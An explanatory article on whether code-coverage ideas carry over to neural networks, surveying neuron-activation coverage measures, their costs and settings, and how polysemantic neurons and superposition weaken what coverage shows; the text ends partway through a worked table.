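# Neural network activations, behaviour and what coverage testing can show

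## What does code coverage tell a software tester?

Code coverage is the share of a program's source code that runs during its tests. Programmers have measured it since the 1960s, mainly to find untested parts of a program. Since 2017 researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, by counting neurons instead of lines of code. The best-known measure is neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that its users assume a higher figure means a better set of tests. How reasonable that assumption is depends on what coverage means for ordinary code and how much of that meaning carries over to neural networks.

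### Networks and tests

A neural network is a long calculation that passes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input.

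For example, suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 1. The sum is 1 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.4, so the activation is 1.4. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1 and the activation zero, and testers would call the neuron inactive on that input.

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A person who reads through the resulting millions of weights will find no rule about pedestrians or stop signs. The network's behaviour is what it outputs across inputs.

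A test consists of an input and a way to judge the output, and a test suite is a set of tests. The judgement is normally based on a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. A fault is a defect that makes the system fail on some inputs. Testers can usually locate the fault in an ordinary program, such as a wrong operator on line 212, but they rarely can in a network, so researchers mostly count wrong outputs instead. Many of these wrong outputs come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network get them wrong.

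### Covering a single decision

Suppose an aircraft program contains the line "if (A and B) then deploy the thrust reversers", with no "else" part. A means that the wheels are on the ground, and B means that the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers have several standards for how thoroughly a test suite exercises such a line. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who check aviation software, ranks them from weak to strong.

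Statement coverage requires only that every statement run at least once, which one test with A and B both true achieves. Branch coverage requires the decision to be true at least once and false at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each of the conditions A and B can change the outcome while the other stays fixed.

| Standard | Tests that satisfy it | Wrong code that passes these tests |
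|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A and B both true | "A or B"; A alone; B alone |
| Branch coverage | both true; both false | "A or B"; A alone; B alone |
| MC/DC | both true; only A false; only B false | none of these three |

If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", tests with full statement coverage would therefore miss the mistake, and so would tests with full branch coverage if the tester happened to choose the pair in the table. The three MC/DC tests would catch it, but they don't prove that the line is correct. Code that checks whether A equals B would pass all three, and only a fourth test, with both conditions false, would reveal the error.

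Exhaustively testing a decision with n conditions takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues cite real airborne software with more than 36 conditions in one expression. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC takes 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Needing so few tests is much of why MC/DC appeals to aviation authorities, who expect it for the most critical airborne software.

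MC/DC can also miss errors in conditions that compare numbers. If an output must switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also satisfy it if the code wrongly switched at 9,000. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 to check the threshold. Testers have to get these values from the requirement, since coverage figures don't show that they are needed.

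### Why an unexecuted line matters

A faulty line can cause a failure only if it runs. A line that no test has executed is therefore a known gap, since the suite can't have found any fault in it. But executing a line doesn't guarantee that the suite will find its faults. The mistyped "or" runs in every suite above, and some of those suites pass.

Aviation testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code the tests did not execute. That code may do something the requirements don't call for, so tests written from them would not normally trigger it. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a way of testing, and they warn against writing tests from the code just to raise the figure. A tester who works from the code tends to assume its actual output is correct. Such tests also can't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because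 there is no code for it to cover.

Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults that a test suite finds. The best-known negative result comes from *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes took five large Java programs and drew 31,000 suites at random from the programs' own tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of small changes to the code, such as negating a condition. A suite scores for each altered version, or mutant, on which at least one of its tests fails.

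When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, coverage and effectiveness rose together in most of the programs. Among suites of equal size, the correlation fell to low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from above 0.8 to essentially zero; for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Bigger suites cover more code and also find more faults, which accounted for a good part of the apparent link. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the aviation rule on MC/DC may add cost without adding quality. However, their random suites rarely came near full coverage, and some older studies had found that the benefit appears only near full coverage.

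One of their results is directly relevant to neural networks. They scored each suite twice, first by the share of all mutants it detected and then by the share it detected of the mutants in code it ran. With suite size held fixed, coverage generally had a moderate correlation with the first score and a low one with the second. The scores differ only in whether they count mutants in code the suite never ran, so a good part of what coverage still predicted was whether the suite ran the mutated code at all, which it must do to detect a mutant.

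Holmes later criticised the method in a paper with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) argues that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way. Developers write tests to exercise a feature, reproduce a bug or reach uncovered code, rather than to hit a target number, and the suite grows as a result. Size and coverage are then so closely tied that fixing one is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection, whatever the cause.

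Correlations can also be misleadingly low in studies that record only whether a test suite found one real fault. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests reveal one fault in the Closure compiler, so a random tenth of the tests finds it 91% of the time. When so many suites find the fault, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This second objection applies less to the 2014 study, which scored suites on thousands of mutants.

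Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison closer to practice. For each of 231 real faults in Java projects, they built a test suite by picking tests one at a time and keeping only those that covered something new, then compared it with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage found the faults more often on average. But when they cut fault-finding suites down to smaller ones that still had full coverage, many no longer found the fault. Coverage seems to be a decent guide to which test to add next, but a poor guide to when to stop adding tests.

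Later evidence has not settled the dispute. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites Kochhar and colleagues, who studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Projects differ in many ways besides their tests, so this is weak evidence about any one test suite.

Language models now write many tests, and the coverage of these tests is often too uniformly high to separate good suites from bad ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the working suites had line coverage close to 100%, and the correlation between coverage and mutation score was 0.11. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) replicated the 2014 work on a larger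 scale, using 101,123 Java tests from 11 models. Models whose suites had higher branch coverage also tended to have higher mutation scores (a correlation of 0.82, from only 13 model settings), but among suites from a single model the correlation mostly stayed below 0.2. Suite size hardly mattered, contrary to the 2014 finding.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models code that already contained the bug. In those cases, coverage was no longer a reliable sign that the tests would find it, which fits the old warning about tests written from the code.

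### What changes in a network

The argument from unexecuted code holds however one judges the correlations, but it has little bearing on neural networks, because they have almost no unexecuted code. The program that runs a network is a short set of instructions to multiply, add and apply ReLU repeatedly, and a single photograph sends it through nearly all of the arithmetic. (Some large language models are a partial exception, because they route each piece of text through only some of their blocks.) Statement coverage is therefore close to complete after one test, and ten thousand more tests add almost nothing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) attributes the problem to the lack of explicit control flow, the branching that sends a program down one path or another. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) agrees that the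 traditional measures can't apply directly, and proposes new ones inspired by MC/DC.

ReLU works like a small "if" statement, passing a neuron's summed input on if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights. If it outputs zero on every test in the suite, those weights have no effect on any of the test outputs, so a bad value among them would go unnoticed. In this respect, the weights are like a line of code that the tests never execute.

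A line of code that doesn't run can't be the faulty line behind a failure. The same inference fails for a neuron's incoming weights, because a bad weight can cause a failure by making the neuron inactive. If training had left the earlier neuron, whose activation was 1.4, with a weight of −1 where −0.2 would have given the right answer, the neuron would output zero, and that zero would make the network get the input wrong. A tester who treats an inactive neuron like an unexecuted line of code therefore loses the one inference that made code coverage safe to use.

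### The conditions behind code coverage

In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (2021), Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory approach the same problem from safety engineering. They start with the case where every test passes but some of the code has not run. This has three possible explanations. The software may be right and the requirements incomplete, so somebody has to write down what the extra code is for. The requirements may be right and the software may do something unnecessary, which a programmer can remove. Or both may be right and the suite may be missing a test. An engineer can look at the lines that did not run and decide which explanation applies.

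Now suppose the idle part is a neuron that stayed at zero throughout testing. The engineer can't trace it to any requirement, and its weights don't show whether it is unnecessary or what input a missing test should contain.

Ashmore and Banks explain the difference by four conditions that they find hold for traditional safety-related software but not for neural networks. The first is a complete set of requirements that is accurate and can be checked. People use neural networks for open-ended problems where no such set exists; for example, nobody has written down what every pedestrian looks like. Second, engineers must be able to break the requirements down until each piece describes a unit small enough to code and test, so that results on the units give confidence in the whole. A network's requirements can be partly broken down, but never to a level that anyone could code against. Third,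 a unit's behaviour must closely follow the structure of its code, whereas they call the link between a network's activations and its behaviour "indirect and not well-understood". Finally, coverage must be easy to measure, and highly optimised hardware may not make individual activations available.

The value of activation coverage depends most on whether a network's structure is linked to its behaviour. The other conditions matter less. Measurement is an engineering nuisance, but researchers who have a network's weights routinely record its activations. Missing requirements are a problem for every kind of network testing, including black-box testing, which doesn't use the internals, so they aren't a specific argument against counting neurons. Ashmore and Banks give their view of the link between structure and behaviour in a slide presentation, without an experiment, so the case for or against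 it has to come from elsewhere.

Ashmore and Banks still suggest using the network measures to decide whether more training data is worth collecting, to compare training data with independent test data, to generate new inputs, and to watch a system in operation for unusual activation patterns (records of which neurons are on and off for a given input). These uses only need activations to differ informatively between inputs, which is a much weaker requirement than the one code coverage meets. Ashmore and Banks also propose choosing the better-covered of two networks that perform equally well, but that would require coverage to track quality.

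## How is coverage of neuron activations measured?

To measure activation coverage, a tester runs a test suite through the network, records every neuron's output on every input, and reduces the records to one number. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen ways of doing this since 2017. Most measure the share of possible events, such as a neuron passing a threshold, that the suite triggered. A few instead measure how widely the activations spread.

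A layer of four neurons is enough to illustrate most of the measures. Suppose a test suite has two inputs, which produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage (NC) comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, a tool that generates tests for neural networks. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

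NC = (neurons with activation above t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

With a threshold of 0.5, input 1 covers neurons 1 and 4 and input 2 covers neuron 2, so NC is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron 4 no longer counts and NC drops to 50%. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the neuron to pass the threshold on all inputs, but the text and the algorithm both require only one.)

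Pei and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike code coverage, would not reach its maximum immediately. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They illustrate the idea with a network that tells cars from faces, where one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Ordinary test photographs rarely show a red nose, so they are unlikely to reveal whether the network mistakes clowns for cars.

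Neuron coverage (NC) does not show whether any test has activated two particular neurons together. For example, if a photograph of a red car activates the "red" neuron and a photograph of an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron, both neurons count as covered, although no test has activated them together.

Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs from the training data can be enough to reach 100% NC. Most later measures were meant to be harder to satisfy.

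### Ranges and rankings

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposes five measures, three of which use the training data as a reference. For these three, the tester first runs the network on all the training inputs and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. Ma and colleagues regard the range between them as the neuron's main working region and everything outside it as corner cases, and they expect defects in both.

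k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached by at least one test input) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose every neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training, and k is 5. A value on a boundary belongs to the section above it. Neuron 1 reaches its top section on input 1 and its bottom section on input 2. Neurons 2 and 4 also reach two sections each, while neuron 3 stays in its bottom section on both inputs. The two inputs therefore cover 7 of the 20 sections, or 35%. They could have covered at most 8, two for each neuron.

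Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts the corner cases. Each neuron has two of them, one above its training range and one below:

NBC = (upper regions reached + lower regions reached) / (2 × number of neurons)

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper regions and divides by the number of neurons. NBC and SNAC are both zero in the example, since no activation leaves the range from 0 to 1. An input that gave neuron 1 an activation of 1.2 would raise NBC to 1/8 and SNAC to 1/4. If the neurons use ReLU, the highest possible NBC here is 4/8, because ReLU never outputs a value below zero and so no input can reach the four lower regions.

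Top-k neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test input. Ma and colleagues based it on interpretability research suggesting that the most active neurons carry useful patterns. Neuron 1 ranks highest on input 1 and neuron 2 on input 2, so top-1 coverage is 2/4. For k = 2, neuron 4 also qualifies, so coverage is 3/4.

Their fifth measure, top-k neuron patterns, does record combinations. It identifies the k most active neurons in each layer for each input, then counts how many different patterns the suite produces. In principle the clown could produce a new pattern. In a large network, however, almost every input does, so the measure does little more than count inputs. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through VGG-19, an image classifier that they count as having 25 layers, and obtained 4,999 patterns with k = 1.

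### From one layer to the next

A neuron matters through its effect on later neurons, which none of the measures above considers. The MC/DC-inspired measures of Sun and colleagues do, by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions that must each be able to change it. A neuron's sign is positive if ReLU passes its sum on unchanged and negative if ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons, a in one layer and b in the next, if

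- a changes sign between the two inputs,
- every other neuron in a's layer keeps its sign, and
- b changes sign.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of such pairs that the test suite covers. In the example, neurons 1, 2 and 4 are on for both inputs and neuron 3 is off for both (assuming its sums were negative). None of their signs change, so coverage is zero regardless of the next layer. A third input with activations (0, 0.8, 0, 0.3) would differ from input 2 only in that neuron 1 is off. Inputs 2 and 3 would then cover every pair made up of neuron 1 and a neuron in the next layer that changed sign.

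The analogy with MC/DC is looser than it looks. A condition in ordinary code is either true or false, so holding it fixed leaves nothing to vary, but a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. This happens in the paper's worked example, where neuron b adds up 2 × a − 7 × c + d, and a, c and d are the activations in the previous layer. The sum is 0.8 on one input, where a is 0.4 and c and d are 0, and −14 on the other, where c is 2 and a and d are 0.

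Sun and colleagues count the pair (a, b) as covered because a switched off, b flipped, and c and d kept their signs. (A sum of exactly zero counts as positive, so c is positive on both inputs.) But the change in c's value is what flipped b. Switching off a alone would have brought b's sum to zero, which still counts as positive. A covered pair is therefore weaker evidence of independent influence than the corresponding result for code.

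Three related measures replace one or both of the sign changes with a change in value. The tester decides how large a change must be to count, for example a doubling. Sun and colleagues added these measures partly because a neuron can change sign when no neuron in the previous layer does, and partly because a large change in value can alter the network's answer without any neuron changing sign.

### Distance from the training data

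Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, rates each test input by its surprise adequacy, which is how much the network's activations on it differ from those on the training data. Kim argues that a good test input is surprising, but not excessively so. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two versions of the measure. One uses the density of training activations around the test input's activations to estimate how likely it is that the network saw something similar in training. The other uses the distance between the test input's activations and the training activations.

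To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test input:

surprise coverage = (buckets with at least one test input) / (all buckets)

As a simplified example, suppose input 1 were the only training input and input 2 the only test. The straight-line distance between their activations is √(0.8² + 0.6² + 0² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. With a maximum of 2 and ten equal buckets, input 2 falls in the sixth bucket, so coverage is 1/10. The published versions are more elaborate, but they also depend on the maximum and bucket width the tester chooses.

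Surprise coverage measures how much of a range of surprise values the tests cover, without identifying which parts of the network they exercise. For this reason, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) class it as non-structural in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage measures on language models.

### Neurons that vary together

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to treating neurons as separate units at all. Neurons in a layer process the input jointly and their outputs are continuous, so sorting each one into "on" or "off" discards much of what the layer is doing. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), uses covariance, which is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their own means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its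 variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute covariances of all m × m combinations and divides by m²; the network's score is the sum over its layers:

NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

In the example, the neurons' mean activations are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.45. Their deviations from these means are 0.4, −0.3, 0 and 0.15 on input 1, and the same with opposite signs on input 2. The covariance of neurons 1 and 2 is therefore −0.12. The absolute values of the sixteen entries in the covariance matrix add up to 0.7225, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of about 0.045.

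A third input whose activations equal the means has zero deviation from them, so adding it would shrink every covariance by a third and lower the sum to about 0.48. An extra test can't lower NC or the other measures that count what the tests have reached. Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by updating the score only when it would rise, so NLC as published would stay at 0.045.

But the order of the tests then matters. If the tester starts with input 3 and then adds inputs 1 and 2, each addition raises the sum, so all three inputs stay in and the sum ends at 0.48 instead of 0.7225. Ren and colleagues, who use the name NLC+ for a version that accepts only inputs that raise the figure, warn that its dependence on order introduces some randomness.

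NLC takes absolute values, so it also doesn't measure whether two neurons rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. If neuron 2 had output 0.8 on input 1 and 0.2 on input 2, it would move with neuron 1 instead of against it, but the sum would still be 0.7225.

NLC has no maximum either. Yuan and colleagues report how much a test set adds to the score from the training data. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the test set added 1.03 on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and 6,006 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Testers can use these figures to rank test suites for the same network, but not to work out how much remains untested.

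Causality-aware coverage, which Ren and colleagues describe as one of the two most advanced measures alongside NLC, treats the network as a diagram of causes. Each connection between neurons is an arrow, and the measure is the share of arrows that a statistical procedure can recover from the activations on the test suite:

causality-aware coverage = (connections recovered from the test data) / (all connections)

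To check the arrow from neuron x to neuron y, the procedure scales down the other neurons that feed into y, most strongly those that vary most closely with x. It then recomputes y and tests whether y still depends on x. If it does, the arrow counts as recovered. Two inputs are far too few for this test, but the example shows that the test cannot detect dependence on a neuron that never varies, such as neuron 3. If the next layer also had four neurons, the procedure could recover at most 12 of the 16 arrows.

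Other researchers have built measures on concepts or on the neurons that contribute most to an output.

### What the measures cost

The tester has to run the test suite through the network anyway, so the table shows only how the additional work grows. The estimates follow Ren and colleagues, except for surprise, where the estimate of computing time follows Yuan and colleagues. In the table, m is the number of neurons in the network, n the number in one layer, e the number of connections, s the number of test inputs and t the number of training inputs. The table omits constant factors.

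| Measure | Values to store | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | m | s × m |
| k-multisection | k × m | s × k × m + t × m |
| Boundary and strong activation | m | s × m + t × m |
| Top-k neuron coverage | m | s × n log n, summed over layers |
| Sign-sign | m + e | s² × m² |
| Distance-based surprise | t × m | s × t × m |
| NLC | n², summed over layers | s × n², summed over layers |
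| Causality-aware | n², summed over chosen layers | s × n², summed over chosen layers, plus e and the statistical tests |

Neuron coverage needs little more than a yes-or-no value for each neuron, while NLC needs about 16.8 million covariances for a single layer of 4,096 neurons. Sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs, and a suite of 10,000 tests has about 50 million pairs.

Surprise becomes slow to compute when the training set is large. Yuan and colleagues found that the distance-based version took more than 12 hours to assess one set of ImageNet test images, while faster measures took minutes. A variant that summarises the training data in advance stores a covariance table for every class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 27,560 neurons by their count, these tables contain about 760 billion numbers in total.

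Coverage was slow to compute partly because existing programs for the older measures looped over neurons one at a time. Computing it took more than 80% of the testing time. Yuan and colleagues rewrote the calculations as matrix operations, which made them over a hundred times faster.

### Generating tests

A coverage report may show that neuron 3 never fired, but it doesn't give an input that would make it fire. *DeepXplore* searches for one by gradient ascent, which changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases a target value.

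The search needs several networks trained for the same task and a starting image that all of them assign to the same class c. The program picks one network, j, at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then alters the image to increase

(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (network j's probability for c) + λ₂ × (activation of n)

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂. The first two terms push network j's prediction away from those of the other networks, and the last pushes the inactive neuron towards its threshold. The search keeps the image once the networks' predictions differ.

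Without limits, such a search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore restrict it to lightening or darkening the whole image, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small dark patches that resemble dirt on a lens. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left on the original photograph but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

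On a laptop, the program found an error in about a second on average across 15 networks. The inputs it generated also had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones. Because the program searches directly for inputs on which networks disagree, these results don't show how much the coverage term contributed to finding errors.

Testers can compare networks instead of labelling thousands of generated images. When two classifiers label the same image differently and only one label can be correct, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison can't detect a mistake that all the networks share, and somebody still has to work out which network is wrong when they disagree.

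A tester with only one network can alter an input in ways that should not affect the answer, and count an error if the network's answer changes. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. DeepTest, which *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists among the tools based on neuron coverage, applies transformations of this kind to images. According to *RobOT* (2021), DeepHunter mutates randomly chosen images, guided by the *DeepGauge* measures.

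Yuan and colleagues used a typical procedure to compare coverage measures. They began with a pool of 1,000 test images. In each round, the program picked an image from the pool and applied a random transformation, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of contrast. If the result raised coverage and stayed close enough to the original, the program added it to the pool. Otherwise, the program tried again, up to 50 times. The search stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

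The check on closeness is necessary because a large enough change can alter the right answer, as turning a 6 upside down does. In this experiment, a change was acceptable if it affected fewer than 20% of the pixels or altered no pixel by more than 40% of the full brightness scale.

The number of images the search kept depended largely on the coverage measure. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10,000 images with NLC, 1,817 with neuron coverage, 10 with boundary coverage and none with k-multisection coverage. Yuan and colleagues explain that random changes rarely push a neuron past a fixed limit, especially in modern networks that keep activations within a narrow range. *DeepXplore* has less trouble with this because it uses the gradient to choose how to change the image.

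### The tester's choices

Most of the measures have settings, and these can change the result more than the tests do. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) computed several measures for LeNet-1, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, and ResNet20, a larger one that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. They used the standard test images for each network.

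| Measure and setting | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.2 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% |
| k-multisection, 10 sections | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| k-multisection, 1,000 sections | 60.2% | 71.2% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 24.7% |
| Value-value (both changes in value) | 100% | 99.6% |

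ResNet20 appears far better tested than LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0.5, but worse tested at 0.75. The images and networks are the same in both rows, and no principle determines which threshold is right.

When each neuron's range is divided into many sections, k-multisection coverage partly reflects the size of the test suite. Ma and colleagues ran 10,000 digit images through LeNet-1 and found coverage of 64.5% with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.3% with 10,000. Even if a neuron's outputs fell evenly and at random across its range, 10,000 images would reach only about 63% of 10,000 sections, because many would land in a section that another image had already reached.

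Boundary coverage depends on the limits beyond which a neuron's output counts as a corner case. With the limits at the lowest and highest training outputs, Ma and colleagues measured 43.3% on LeNet-1. Moving each limit outwards by half a standard deviation of the neuron's output reduced this to 17.3%, and moving it by a full standard deviation reduced it to 8.7%. Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for the same network design and digit dataset. The difference presumably comes from how the two copies were trained or how the programs recorded activations.

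Testers have to decide what counts as a neuron. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 neurons in 176 layers of ResNet-50, while Yuan and colleagues count 27,560 in 54 layers, probably because only the larger count includes auxiliary steps such as rescaling. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, Ren and colleagues count the outputs of each block's two main parts and some of the values inside them, but not the intermediate vectors that determine which words the transformer relates to each other.

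Coverage settings that suit one network may be useless for another. One measure groups activations into clusters and counts a new cluster whenever an input's activations are far enough from the existing clusters. Yuan and colleagues found that a distance threshold suitable for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was so small on ImageNet that every image formed its own cluster, and they had to multiply it by a hundred. They add that earlier papers give hardly any guidance on choosing such settings.

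## Why does an activation not identify a behaviour?

One neuron often serves several purposes, networks with very different activations can behave identically, and inputs that activate the same neurons can get different outputs. Activation coverage would be easy to interpret if every neuron did one identifiable job, as the earlier example of a network with a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron roughly assumes. Activating a neuron would then exercise its job, and an inactive neuron would point to something the tests had left out.

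### One neuron, several features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or the name of a famous person. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, a neuron that corresponds to the word "blue" must be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation must also push the output towards or away from blue things. Neuron coverage (NC) checks only that the neuron was active at least once.

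Some neurons do match a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, but adds that such clean matches seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50. One was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, the other on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. If a test suite already contains a photograph of a clock that activates the second neuron, adding a photograph of an ostrich can't raise NC through that neuron, even if the suite has no other birds.

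Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) estimated how many meanings a typical neuron has in *NeuronScope*. They collected the passages of text that activated each neuron most strongly, had a language model describe them, split the description into separate conditions and grouped the similar ones. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings on average, depending on the layer. The averages for two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, were between 2.2 and 2.5. These figures depend on how finely the program groups the conditions, and they leave out text that activates a neuron only weakly. The descriptions were also far from complete, since the activations predicted from them had average correlations of only 0.39 to 0.66 with the real ones.

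Some of the overlap comes from shared words rather than unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied nine language models using 407 words with more than one meaning, such as "bank". Two sentences that used the same word in different senses produced more similar activations than two sentences that used different words for the same thing. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively. A neuron that seems to respond to both lenders and riversides may therefore just respond to the word "bank", which is arguably a single feature.

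This distinction matters for interpretability, but it doesn't help testers much. NC counts the neuron as covered once a sentence about a river bank activates it, regardless of how the network handles sentences about lenders. In any case, when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had labelled polysemantic, although they regard this as a lower bound.

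### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed proportion in which the layer's neurons activate together. A layer of n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

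Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that compress a list of features, x, into a shorter list of numbers, h, and then try to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make x′ as close to x as possible, counting errors on more important features more heavily. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

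The network had five features to store and only two numbers to store them in. How many it stored depended on how often the features were absent. When they were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

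The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. The simplest case has two features and a single stored number, h, with the first feature stored as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is present, h is 1, decoding gives (1, −1), and ReLU turns this into the correct answer, (1, 0). The network also recovers the second feature when it is present alone. But if both are fully present, h is 1 − 1 = 0, and the network recovers neither.

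Training doesn't remove this error because the two features rarely appear together. For example, if each feature appears independently in one input in a thousand, both appear in one in a million. A random suite of 10,000 inputs then has about a 1% chance of including an input that triggers the error.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a layer of 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each neuron handled a single feature. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic when each feature was present 10% of the time, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

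Many of these neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature, and their weaker ones from a mixture. The NC threshold therefore affects what coverage means as well as how hard it is to achieve. For such a neuron, passing a high threshold suggests that the main feature was present, but any of several features could take it past a low one.

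Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to larger networks, although they note that real networks also mix clean and polysemantic neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says only that their work shows superposition occurs in at least some situations. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa cite research in which such neurons formed even though the network had enough room to keep its features apart. For coverage, however, it makes little difference why a neuron responds to several features.

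### An example with six features

In an invented example, a layer of four neurons represents six features, A to F, each of which switches on two neurons. A neuron in the next layer is supposed to detect feature A by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. When two features occur together, their activations add up.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Detector for A |
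|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
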